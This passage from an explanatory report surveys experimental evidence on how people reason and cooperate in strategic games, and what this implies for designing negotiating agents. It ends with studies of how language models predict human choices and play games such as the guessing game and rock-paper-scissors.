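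Most of the games gave each player just three actions, which may be too few to reveal deep reasoning, but the estimate was even lower, at 0.22, in the four games with more than five actions. A more serious problem is that the cognitive hierarchy doesn't model mistakes separately, so it treats careless players as if they did not reason. Quantal level-k, which does model mistakes separately, put 32% of players at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. Burchardi and Penczynski, who examined players' strategies more directly in a single game, put 20% to 42% at level 0. About a third therefore seems a reasonable estimate for level 0, although these players may follow simple rules instead of choosing at random.

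The exact depth of reasoning may matter less to an agent than this dispute suggests. In Nagel's guessing game, lowering the average from 1.5 steps of reasoning to 0.73 raises the cognitive hierarchy model's recommended guess only from 22.3 to 27, and the best guess was about halfway between them.

For practical use, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend a cognitive hierarchy in which everyone above level 0 makes quantal errors and allows for the errors of others. With two parameters, it predicted slightly better than the original quantal level-k did with five. They suggest starting with an average of 1.12 steps and, for payoffs in cents, a precision of 0.20. At that precision, a player who expects one of two actions to pay 5 cents more chooses it 73% of the time, and 98% of the time if the difference is 20 cents.

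### A neural network as the yardstick

*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) tested similar models on far more games, though simpler ones. A program generated 1,208 games with two players and two actions each. Counting each player's side separately gives 2,416 decision problems. The researchers recruited 4,900 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 4,673 completed the experiment. Each played 20 games, with a new partner every time, and saw no results until the end. Together they made 93,460 choices.

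Even a perfect theory could not predict every choice, so it is hard to judge a model's accuracy without knowing how much of people's behaviour is predictable. To estimate this, Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the share of people choosing each action from a game's eight payoffs. They then measured each model's *completeness*, which is 0% for random guessing and 100% for the network. For squared error, the formula is:

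completeness = (error of random guessing − error of model) / (error of random guessing − error of network)

One simple model combines a single step of reasoning with quantal errors and a dislike of risk. Its squared error was 0.0218, compared with 0.0875 for random guessing and 0.0073 for the network. Its completeness, the share of the network's improvement over guessing that it achieves, is therefore 0.0657/0.0802, or 82%. Zhu and colleagues also calculated completeness using R² and averaged the two results. R² here measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the real choices.

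| Model | Squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.0875 | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.1625 | 24% (R² only) |
| One step of reasoning, errors, dislike of risk | 0.0218 | 82% |
| Two steps, with error rates that depend on the game | 0.0109 | 96% |
| Mixture of steps and error rates that both depend on the game | 0.0096 | 97% |
| Neural network | 0.0073 | 100% |

The 24% figure overstates how well Nash equilibrium predicts people's choices. Its squared error was almost twice that of random guessing, so Zhu and colleagues based its completeness on R² alone. Equilibrium has some success in identifying the more popular action, but its predictions are much too confident. If 70% of people choose an action and equilibrium predicts that everyone will, the squared error is 0.09, while a prediction of 50% has an error of 0.04. The same kind of overconfidence made the equilibrium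 planner do badly with the error-prone courier.

The model with 82% completeness assumes that people are equally error-prone in every game. When Zhu and colleagues instead let a neural network set the error rates for each game, completeness rose to 96%, even with everyone fixed at two steps of reasoning. Letting the number of steps vary as well added only one percentage point. The network set both how often people err and how often they expect others to err, and people's own error rate mattered more. People seem to differ from game to game mainly in how well they can work out their own best response.

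Zhu and colleagues looked for features that went with higher error rates, to find out what makes a game hard. People made more errors when reaching an equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, when their payoffs varied widely, and when their best action depended on what the other player did. They made fewer errors when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. An index built from such features explained about a third of the variation in the estimated error rates.

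In a second experiment, with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants, people took longer over games that scored as harder on the index and were less sure of their answers. Both correlations were weak, at 0.23 and 0.24. A designer could still adjust an agent's expectations for difficulty, for example by assuming more errors from a customer comparing complicated contracts than from one comparing two prices for the same book.

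### Payoff changes that leave the equilibrium alone

Equilibrium predicts some games well, but this can be a coincidence. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had economics students play pairs of similar games, once each, for money. The students behaved much as equilibrium predicts in one game of each pair, but a change in the payoffs made the prediction fail in the other, often even though the equilibrium stayed the same.

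One pair of games used the traveler's dilemma. Two players each claim an amount between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower of the two claims, and the player with the higher claim also pays a penalty to the other. The best response to any claim above 180 is to claim one cent less, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180. When the penalty was 180 cents, nearly 80% of players claimed 180. When it was 5 cents, about the same proportion claimed 300.

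Goeree and Holt also used a game like Ann and Bob's, in which Ann chooses heads half the time in equilibrium, no matter how large her prize for matching on heads.

| Ann's prize for matching on heads | Equilibrium share choosing heads | Actual share choosing heads |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% |

The players in Bob's position anticipated this. When Ann's prize was 320 cents, 84% of them chose tails, close to the 87.5% that equilibrium predicts.

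A third pair of games tested coordination. Two players each chose an effort level from 110 to 170 and received the lower of the two levels, minus a cost for their own effort. Each unit of effort cost 0.1 in one game and 0.9 in the other. In both games, any effort level is an equilibrium if both players choose it. Players mostly chose the highest effort when the cost was low and the lowest when it was high. Equilibrium theory allows both results but doesn't explain the change. The change makes sense if players were unsure what their partner would choose, because each unit of effort above the partner's level loses 0.9 in the high-cost game and only 0.1 in the other.

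In another game, 68% of the players in one role chose the only action that is not part of any equilibrium. Whatever the other player did, this action paid slightly less than the best alternative, but it avoided the risk of a large loss. When Goeree and Holt added 300 cents to every payoff so that nobody could lose money, 64% still chose it.

Goeree and Holt picked these games for their contrasts, so the results are a poor guide to how often equilibrium fails but better evidence of why. Whether a set of choices is an equilibrium depends only on whether anyone could gain by changing their own choice, but people also respond to how much they could gain or lose. Models with quantal errors include this effect. The players were not complete beginners, as they had just played ten rounds of a different game.

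### When practice leads to equilibrium

People often move closer to equilibrium with experience, and they can do so without reasoning more deeply. Nagel's players approached it in the two-thirds game while their reasoning stayed only about two steps deep. In the four-thirds game, the best guess was 100 from the second round onwards. The share of players who chose it rose from 16% in that round to 59% in the third and 68% in the fourth. People evidently learn an equilibrium faster when the best response stays the same from round to round.

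Nagel cites a market experiment by Alvin Roth and colleagues, with ten buyers and one seller, in which outcomes also began far from equilibrium and approached it in later rounds. But in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, play stayed far from equilibrium.

Practice can even lead people away from equilibrium. In a repeated version of the traveler's dilemma that Goeree and Holt describe, players made claims between 80 and 200 cents, and the equilibrium was again the lowest claim. With a penalty of 5 cents, the average claim rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth. With a penalty of 80 cents, it had fallen to 81 by the final rounds. When the penalty is small, undercutting the other player gains little, and both players earn far more if neither does it. An agent that expected experienced players to claim 80 in both versions would guess more than 100 cents too low in the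 version with the small penalty.

### Professional sport

Professional athletes should be the people most likely to play an equilibrium in a zero-sum game, because they have years of practice, strong incentives and opponents who study their habits. In equilibrium, a player who randomises between two directions must win equally often with each, since otherwise the player would win more by using the better one more often. The player's choices should also follow no pattern that an opponent could predict.

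In *Professionals play minimax*, Palacios-Huerta (2003) found both features in 1,417 soccer penalty kicks. Scoring rates differed significantly between the two sides for only two of the 22 kickers studied, and chance alone would be expected to produce one. However, these kickers faced many different goalkeepers, and the equilibrium may vary with the opponent.

Tennis provides more data on each pair of opponents. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, analysed nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 professional matches. Among men, servers won about equally often whether they served to the receiver's left or right, as equilibrium predicts. Among women, the two win rates were less equal, and play clearly departed from equilibrium when the receiver was in the lower half of the rankings. Even so, the women came much closer to equilibrium than students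 do in comparable laboratory games. Both men and women followed patterns from one serve to the next, which equilibrium does not allow, though higher-ranked men did so less.

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They added serves aimed at the receiver's body, allowed the chance of success to depend on the score and the direction of previous serves, and found unequal chances of winning across serve directions for most of the top players they studied. They calculated that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing better directions, if Djokovic did not adapt. Small improvements add up quickly under tennis scoring, where a server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of service games.

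These two results can both hold, because a server can win equally often serving left and right over a whole match and still have exploitable habits at particular scores or after particular serves. Anderson and colleagues attribute the lost points mainly to players' mistaken beliefs about which serves work. Equilibrium is therefore a good first guess about how a professional will play, but an agent with detailed records may still find patterns to exploit.

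The evidence from other sports is mixed. Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, found that play in baseball and American football departs from equilibrium. Anderson and colleagues also review strong evidence against equilibrium in where baseball pitchers aim and in what football teams do on first down.

It is also unclear whether experts carry their skill into unfamiliar games. In *Experientia Docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) had professional soccer players play an abstract laboratory game with the same structure as a penalty kick. The professionals played very close to equilibrium, much closer than college students did. But Gauriot and colleagues report that Levitt, List and Reiley could not replicate the result, and that Wooders argued the original data were inconsistent with equilibrium. In another study, expert chess players, who should be good at reasoning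 backwards from the end of a game, did so no more than typical students in a simple game that called for it. An agent should therefore judge people's experience by the task in front of them, and treat a professional poker player who is buying a house for the first time as a beginner.

### Choosing a starting point for an agent

For strangers in an unfamiliar one-off interaction, the best-supported prior is that people use few steps of reasoning and make frequent errors, and that about a third of them ignore the other side's interests. The agent should expect more errors when the choice is complicated. It should put more weight on equilibrium if the other actors have practised the same task, get quick feedback and lose a lot by making mistakes. If it has thousands of records from similar interactions, a neural network may predict better than any of the formulas, though the simple 82% model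 predicts well with very few parameters.

A more accurate forecast doesn't always improve the agent's payoff. In the courier example, putting most staff on the morning is the best choice whenever the chance of a morning visit is above 22%, so the agent gains nothing from learning that the chance is 38% rather than 30%. Completeness measures average accuracy over many games, but an agent needs accuracy near the probabilities at which its best action changes.

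These figures may not hold for more important decisions. Participants in Zhu and colleagues' main experiment earned $2 plus a bonus of at most 50 cents, and Wright and Leyton-Brown's data came mostly from students playing for points worth between 1 and 10 cents each. People might think more carefully about a mortgage, but it is also much harder to understand than a table of eight numbers. The participants saw everyone's payoffs on the screen, which buyers and sellers rarely do. Zhu and colleagues also left out games that have an equilibrium only when players randomise, such as the penalty kick, so we can learn little from their results about contests in which people try to be unpredictable. Their participants also knew they were playing another person, and might have chosen differently against a machine.

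Both comparisons also test predictions about a group, which can hide large differences between its members. Suppose 70% of customers accept an agent's first offer. Each customer might have a 70% chance of accepting, or 70% might always accept and the rest never do. An agent that meets each customer once can't distinguish these cases. But if a customer who accepted last time comes back, the chance that they accept again is 70% in the first case and nearly 100% in the second.

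## How often people cooperate, return trust and punish

A customer who turns down a profitable offer may have misread it, or may have understood it and resented how small her share of the gain was. Economists have studied motives like this with a few games in which the selfish choice is easy to work out but many people choose differently.

### Unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if she refuses, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who expects this offers as little as possible.

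*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) summarises several such meta-analyses. The most common offer is half, and fewer than 4% of offers are a tenth or less. When experimenters ask responders for the smallest share they would accept, the average answer is 27%.

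Self-interest alone can justify a generous offer in the ultimatum game. According to Schank and Miller, the rejection rate falls roughly in a straight line, from very high for the lowest offers to very low for an even split. If it falls from 100% for an offer of nothing to zero for an even split, a responder accepts a share *s* of up to one half with probability 2*s*, and the proposer earns 2*s*(1 − *s*) of the money on average. Offering 10% then earns 18%, offering 40% earns 48%, and offering half earns 50%. A selfish proposer who knew this would offer half, while an agent that relied on the equilibrium prediction and offered 10% would earn little more than a third as much.

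In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula that explains why people refuse money. With two players, each player's utility is:

*U* = own payoff − α × max(other's payoff − own payoff, 0) − β × max(own payoff − other's payoff, 0)

Here α is how much a person minds having less than the other player, and β is how much they mind having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α. Suppose a responder with an α of 0.5 is offered $2 out of $10. If she accepts, she will have $6 less than the proposer, for a utility of 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. If she refuses, both players get nothing and her utility is 0, so she refuses. She would accept $3, which gives her a utility of 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1.

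In general, a responder accepts any share above α/(1 + 2α), which is 25% in this example. The average minimum acceptable share of 27% corresponds to an α of about 0.6. A proposer prefers an even split for its own sake only if β is above 0.5, so many even offers may come from people who expect a lower offer to be refused.

### Repaying trust

Repaying someone's trust can cost much more than refusing a small offer. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* describes a 1995 experiment on trust in which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe gave $10 to each member of 32 pairs of students. The sender in each pair could pass any part of the $10 to an anonymous receiver. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the receiver could return as much as she liked. A selfish receiver returns nothing, so a selfish sender who expects this sends nothing.

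30 of the 32 senders sent something, and the average was $5.16. On average, they got back about 50 cents less than they sent, but few receivers behaved like the average. Of the 28 receivers whose partners sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and 12 returned more than their partner had sent.

Berg and colleagues then showed these results to new pairs before they played. This time, 6 of 24 receivers returned $1 or nothing, and 13 returned more than their partner had sent. Senders gained $1.10 on average. The rise in repayments was significant only at the 10% level, so it is weak evidence that publishing a record of past behaviour makes people more trustworthy.

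Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, *Trust games*, covers 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, senders passed on 50% of their money and receivers returned 37% of what was available to them, according to *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024). When the experimenter triples the money sent, a sender breaks even if the receiver returns a third, so a 37% return brings back about $1.11 for each dollar sent.

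That margin is small and can disappear. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* reports two experiments in which senders passed on 29% and 38% of their money, and receivers returned only 60% and 47% of the amount sent. Because the worldwide average is so close to break-even, an agent needs evidence about the setting it works in before it trusts strangers with money.

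People may also send money without expecting it back. Kovacs and colleagues ran the game with 7,236 adults in representative samples from six rich countries. The best predictor of how much people sent was how much they gave away in a *dictator game*, where the recipient cannot send anything back. It accounted for 13% of the variation in the amounts sent, more than people's expected returns did.

### Conditional cooperation

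Public-goods games show how generosity changes when people watch each other. In the version that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used, each member of a group of four has 20 tokens and earns:

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × the group's total contributions

Contributing a token costs the giver 0.6 on balance. If nobody contributes, each earns 20, but each would earn 32 if everyone gave everything.

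Forty-four students in Zurich said how much they would contribute, and the average was 6.7 tokens. They also filled in a table stating what they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three group members, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die roll then made one member's table binding in each group, so careless answers could cost money. They played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

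| Type | Students (of 44) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 22 | Rises with what others give, but is usually no more than their average |
| Free rider | 13 | Nothing, whatever others give |
| Hump-shaped | 6 | Close to the others' average up to about 10 tokens, then falling |
| Other | 3 | No clear pattern, or one token throughout |

The sample of 44 students is small, but *Conditional Cooperation* (Gächter 2007) reviewed later experiments and found the same two main types. All the students had answered ten questions about the rules correctly, though some may still have been confused and copied the others.

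Inequality aversion can also produce conditional cooperation. If the other three give the same amount, someone who gives one token less than they do gains 0.6 tokens and ends up one token ahead of each of them. A person whose β is above 0.6 would rather match them.

When groups play repeatedly, contributions usually decline. If a group has one free rider and three conditional cooperators who match the average that the other members gave in the previous round, the cooperators' contributions fall quickly. When the cooperators start at 10 tokens, each sees two people give 10 and one give nothing, so each gives 6.7 in the second round. By the fifth round, they each give about 2. Contributions can also decline without free riders. If all four members are conditional cooperators who start at 10 tokens and then give 90% of the others' previous average, each gives less than 4 by the tenth round.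 Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline in real groups mainly to this wish to give somewhat less than others.

Low contributions can be a poor guide to what people would do with a more cooperative partner. An agent that joined the free rider's group in the fifth round could easily conclude that everyone was selfish. But if it took the free rider's place and gave 10 tokens every round, the other three would be giving more than 8 again within four rounds.

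Groups can also stop the decline if members can punish each other. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let players pay to reduce another member's earnings after seeing what everyone gave. People punished free riders heavily, and more so the further their contributions fell below the group's standard. Contributions rose, and in groups that stayed together they came close to the maximum. If all players were selfish, no one would have paid to punish and contributions would have been zero.

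### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

Someone who expects to meet the same partner again has a selfish reason to cooperate. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combines 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated versions, players know the chance that another round will follow each round. When a repeated game ends, players start a new one, usually with a different partner.

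The table gives Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates of how many people cooperate in the opening round, for one set of payoffs.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners cooperate about half the time and give little thought to the future. With experience, people cooperate much more if the relationship is likely to last and much less if it is not.

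Even when cooperation is an equilibrium, experienced players often don't cooperate. By the seventh game, 49% opened by cooperating in versions where cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 14% where it wasn't. Cooperation depends heavily on how risky it is to trust the other player. Suppose each suspect thinks the other will either stay silent until betrayed or confess every time. If the chance of another case is 50%, a suspect should stay silent only if he is at least 83% sure that the other will stay silent until betrayed. If the chance is 90%, he needs to be only 17% sure. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation only where the required confidence was low.

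Three simple strategies accounted for most play in 15 of the 17 versions where researchers had identified strategies. They were constant defection (the equivalent of always confessing), cooperating until the partner's first defection, and *tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move. Very few people cooperated unconditionally. People were also 12 percentage points more likely to open by cooperating with a new partner if their previous partner had opened that way.

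Kindness explains little of this cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite an experiment in which how much people gave in a dictator game did not predict whether they cooperated in versions of the repeated game where cooperation was an equilibrium. In another, players could make their choice depend on whether the current round was the last, and they defected more often if it was.

### Differences between societies

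Most of these participants were students in rich countries. Henrich (2000) ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon and with a group in Los Angeles. The Machiguenga offered 26% of the stake on average, compared with 48% in Los Angeles, and rejected only one offer.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001). Average offers ranged from 26% to 58%, and no society matched the selfish prediction. Offers were higher where people traded more in markets and relied more on cooperation outside the family for their livelihood. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates a debt. The Fehr-Schmidt formula cannot explain those refusals with any plausible values, since anyone with a β below 1 would accept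 such an offer rather than get nothing.

How people punish also varies from place to place. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports on public-goods games run in 16 cities. In some, such as Boston and Copenhagen, people mostly punished free riders, and contributions were high. In others, including Athens and Muscat, many people also punished members who had contributed more than they themselves had, and the threat of punishment raised cooperation much less. An agent that publicly rewards generous users, or lets users penalise each other, could therefore get very different results in different places.

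### Lost wallets

In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had research assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, museums, post offices and public offices in 40 countries. Each wallet was transparent and held a shopping list, usually a key, and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. A selfish employee would ignore a wallet without money, because writing an email takes effort, and would keep the money from a wallet that had some.

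Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. The reporting rate there rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one.

Only 18% of 299 members of the public and 29% of 279 leading academic economists expected reporting to rise with the amount of money. The public, who were offered a bonus for accuracy, predicted on average that Americans would report 73% of empty wallets, 65% of those with the smaller sum and 55% of those with the larger one. The economists predicted 69%, 69% and 66%. People overestimated how many empty wallets would be reported and misjudged how larger sums would affect reporting, so a designer who relies on intuition could make both mistakes.

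Cohn and colleagues point out that theories of altruism, including Fehr and Schmidt's, also predict less honesty as the sum grows, because people care about strangers less than about themselves. They propose that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and that this dislike can grow faster than the temptation to keep the money. In surveys, respondents said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Altruism also mattered. Leaving out the key, which is useful only to its owner, lowered reporting by 9 percentage points.

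Honesty varied between countries, with average reporting rates from 14% to 76%. Scientific American notes that the study cannot show what passers-by would do with a wallet they found on the street. Front-desk staff may feel that looking after lost property is part of their job.

### Being watched and higher stakes

There is only weak evidence that people behave well in these experiments because researchers are watching, as critics suspect. In Berg and colleagues' trust game, nobody could link a decision to a person, and most senders still sent money. Johnson and Mislin found no significant effect of such procedures across the trust-game literature. In *Does eye-tracking have an effect on economic behavior?*, recording participants' eye movements made no detectable difference to ultimatum offers or acceptances. Outside the laboratory, Cohn and colleagues found that security cameras and bystanders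 did not meaningfully explain why employees reported wallets more often when they contained money.

Stakes matter more. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that with larger sums, proposers offer a smaller share and responders reject less often. This also counts against the Fehr-Schmidt formula, in which a responder who refuses $2 out of $10 would refuse $200 out of $1,000. An agent negotiating over a house should therefore expect fewer refusals out of resentment than these experiments suggest. It shouldn't assume that higher stakes always make people more selfish, because people were more likely to return lost wallets that held more money. But even the larger sum was under $100, and people could be less honest when much more is at stake.

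### A starting mixture of types

The trust and public-goods experiments give similar proportions. Across both of Berg and colleagues' treatments, 52 receivers had partners who sent more than $1. Of these, 25 (48%) returned more than the partner had sent, and 18 (35%) returned $1 or nothing. In Zurich, 50% were conditional cooperators and 30% were free riders. In a one-off dealing with an ordinary person in a rich country, an agent can reasonably start by assuming that about half of people return cooperation, about a third take what they can, and the rest fall in between. It should expect very few people to cooperate unconditionally.

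These proportions describe only what people are trying to do, so the agent still has to allow for errors and shallow reasoning in every group. Because societies differ so much, it should also adjust the proportions when it has local data.

In a lasting relationship, an agent should expect more cooperation than this mixture implies, because free riders also gain by keeping a good partner. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of a person's aims. Suppose an agent considers only conditional cooperators and free riders, and gives a new supplier a 60% chance of being the first and a 40% chance of being the second. Conditional cooperators always deliver honestly, and free riders do so 90% of the time while they expect more orders. After five honest deliveries, the chance that the supplier is a free rider has fallen only from 40% to 28%. If the supplier knows that the sixth order will be the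 last, the agent should pay on delivery.

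## What language-model agents assume about others, and how they play

Many of the agents that now buy, sell and negotiate run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. These agents pick up assumptions about how others behave during training, so nobody has to supply them. To study these assumptions, researchers ask the language model to predict what people will do, or have it play games and infer its assumptions from its choices.

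### Predicting people's gambles

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several language models to predict people's recorded choices in 9,831 problems. Each problem was a choice between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule.

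These two numbers make the difference look somewhat larger than it is. GPT-4o named one gamble for each problem, as the rule does, while the human data are the shares of people who chose each gamble, which can't match an all-or-nothing rule as closely. But GPT-4o's predictions also correlated at only 0.61 with people's choices.

Reasoning step by step had a mixed effect on accuracy. For GPT-4 Turbo, a slightly older model, it raised the correlation with people's choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but also raised the squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. The model got slightly better at identifying the more popular gamble, but overestimated how many people would choose it. Forecasts of one-off games based on Nash equilibrium have the same fault. Oddly, when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

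They also tested the reverse task, inferring what someone likes from what they choose. The models compared 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing that sweet over two others is stronger evidence than choosing it over one. GPT-4o's ranking had a 0.97 correlation with people's ranking. Both rankings were close to what Bayes' rule implies if the chooser is noisily rational.

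Like language models, people assume that others are more rational than they really are, at least when interpreting their choices, so the model's mistake is hard to notice. A user who reads an agent's explanation of why a customer bought something will probably find it sensible, even if the agent is bad at predicting what the customer will buy next.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models from 2023 and 2024 classic questions from psychology. The larger and newer models were more rational on questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, but more like people on questions about preferences, including choices between gambles. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six preference questions, while the older Claude 2 did so for one. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that stronger models were more rational about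 gambles too, even when the models chose for themselves. The difference is probably due to the questions used. Bini and colleagues used a few famous ones, and people's usual answers to them may have been in the models' training data, which is much less likely for thousands of separate gambles.

### Guessing how far others reason

Unlike gambles, which involve no other player, the guessing game can show how much reasoning a model expects from its opponents. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2024 play the game in 16 set-ups that researchers had already tried with people. Each model answered 50 times per set-up, after reading a description of its opponents. The table shows four set-ups with 18 players. The best guess is the target fraction multiplied by the average that people chose.

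| Opponents and target | People's average | Best guess | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, half of the average | 27.1 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| Students, two-thirds of the average | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 9.8 |
| First-year economics students, two-thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 13.5 |
| Game theory conference audience, two-thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

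Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models tend to see their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. All three models in the table guessed lower than people in every row, but that doesn't by itself show they overrated their opponents, because a player who wants to win should guess lower than the average. Comparing the models' guesses with the best guesses gives a more mixed result. The models clearly overrated the conference audience. GPT-4o's guess of 5.9 makes sense only if the audience averages about 9, and it actually averaged 19. Against students, some guesses were too low and others too high.

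The guesses are harder to interpret because the instructions told the model that it had the same skills and knowledge as its opponents. A low guess could be a poor imitation of a student or a good reply to one. The models did adjust their guesses to the descriptions of their opponents, except for the small Llama 3.1 8B, which guessed between about 32 and 48 in every set-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, averaged 6.7 against people who had scored well on a test of careful thinking and 41.9 against people who had scored badly.

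The models' own reasoning was also incomplete. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so a player who chooses 0 cannot lose, but none of the five models chose it reliably.

### Tests on models from 2026

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 12 tasks. These included predicting people's moves in economic games and playing the two-thirds game against records of real players. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 stood out overall, but the benchmark was hard for every model.

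One common weakness was underestimating how much people differ from each other. General-purpose models did this even though they predicted people's average behaviour better than models specially trained on behavioural data. This error can lead to bad decisions even if the average is right. Suppose half of a shop's customers would pay up to $10 for an item and half would pay up to $20. An agent that expects everyone to pay up to $15 will charge $15, sell to half of them and take in $7.50 per customer. Charging either $10 or $20 would have brought in $10 per customer.

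It is therefore too early to say that the bias towards rationality has gone, because none of the 2026 studies discussed here, including BehaviorBench, repeats Liu and colleagues' gambles. The newer models seem to have a reasonable idea of the average person, but they still expect people to be too similar. A designer can reduce this problem by giving the agent a distribution of behaviour from real data. Huang and colleagues found that further training on varied behavioural records could improve predictions of both individuals and the population.

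### Beliefs that don't reach the action

An accurate prediction helps an agent only if the agent acts on it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for failures to do so inside three openly available models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest of their games, the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent who chose at random with fixed probabilities. Just before each choice, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity, the numbers from which it computes its answer. They fitted a simple formula to estimate the opponent's probabilities from those numbers, and they call this estimate the model's *internal belief*.

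These internal beliefs were more accurate than the beliefs the models stated when asked directly, in four of the five comparisons across three kinds of game. But the models made poor use of them. In the two-action game, a best response to the internal belief would have earned a higher payoff than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. Llama's play got it only 34% of the way from the payoff of random choice to the best possible payoff.

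To test whether the beliefs influenced the choices, Sobotka and colleagues altered the internal activity to resemble a different belief. In the two-action game, the model's choices moved in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the belief into the instructions changed the choices much more, but didn't consistently raise the payoff. By the tenth round, the models' internal updates matched Bayes' rule less than half as well as they had at the start, and the models were reacting too little to new evidence.

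There are two reasons not to read too much into the word "belief". A formula trained directly on the list of past moves predicted the opponent's probabilities almost as well, so in this game the internal belief may be little more than a tally. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing. The result is a warning about agents that answer quickly, and about testing an agent by asking what it expects. An agent can hold the right information about its opponent and still describe the opponent badly or ignore the information when it chooses a move.

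### How people and models track an opponent

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, compared the structure of human and model strategies in rock-paper-scissors. In their data, 411 people each played 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs, and language models played under nearly the same conditions. Every program followed a pattern that an attentive player could exploit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did against the programs that followed fixed rules, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. After more rounds, people won at a similar rate.

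To explain the difference, the researchers used an AI system called AlphaEvolve to write thousands of short programs that predict a player's next move. For each kind of player, they picked the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one. All the chosen programs forecast the opponent's next move from its past moves, but they kept different records:

| Player | What the best simple program records about the opponent |
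|---|---|
| People | How often it plays each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often it plays each move after each previous move |
| GPT-5.1 | A still larger table, with 27 entries instead of 9 |

Suppose an opponent cycles from rock to paper to scissors. It plays each move a third of the time, so a record of how often it plays each move doesn't help predict the next one, while a record of which move follows which predicts every move. People can still learn to beat this opponent using the first kind of record, because their program also learns which of their own moves have paid off in similar situations. None of the programs accounts for an opponent who is also studying the player. In level-k terms, they are all at level 1, so even the strongest models are vulnerable to an opponent who sets up a pattern and then breaks it.

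The programs are only hypotheses about how each player thinks, but they predict well. The human program predicted the models significantly less accurately than the models' own programs did.

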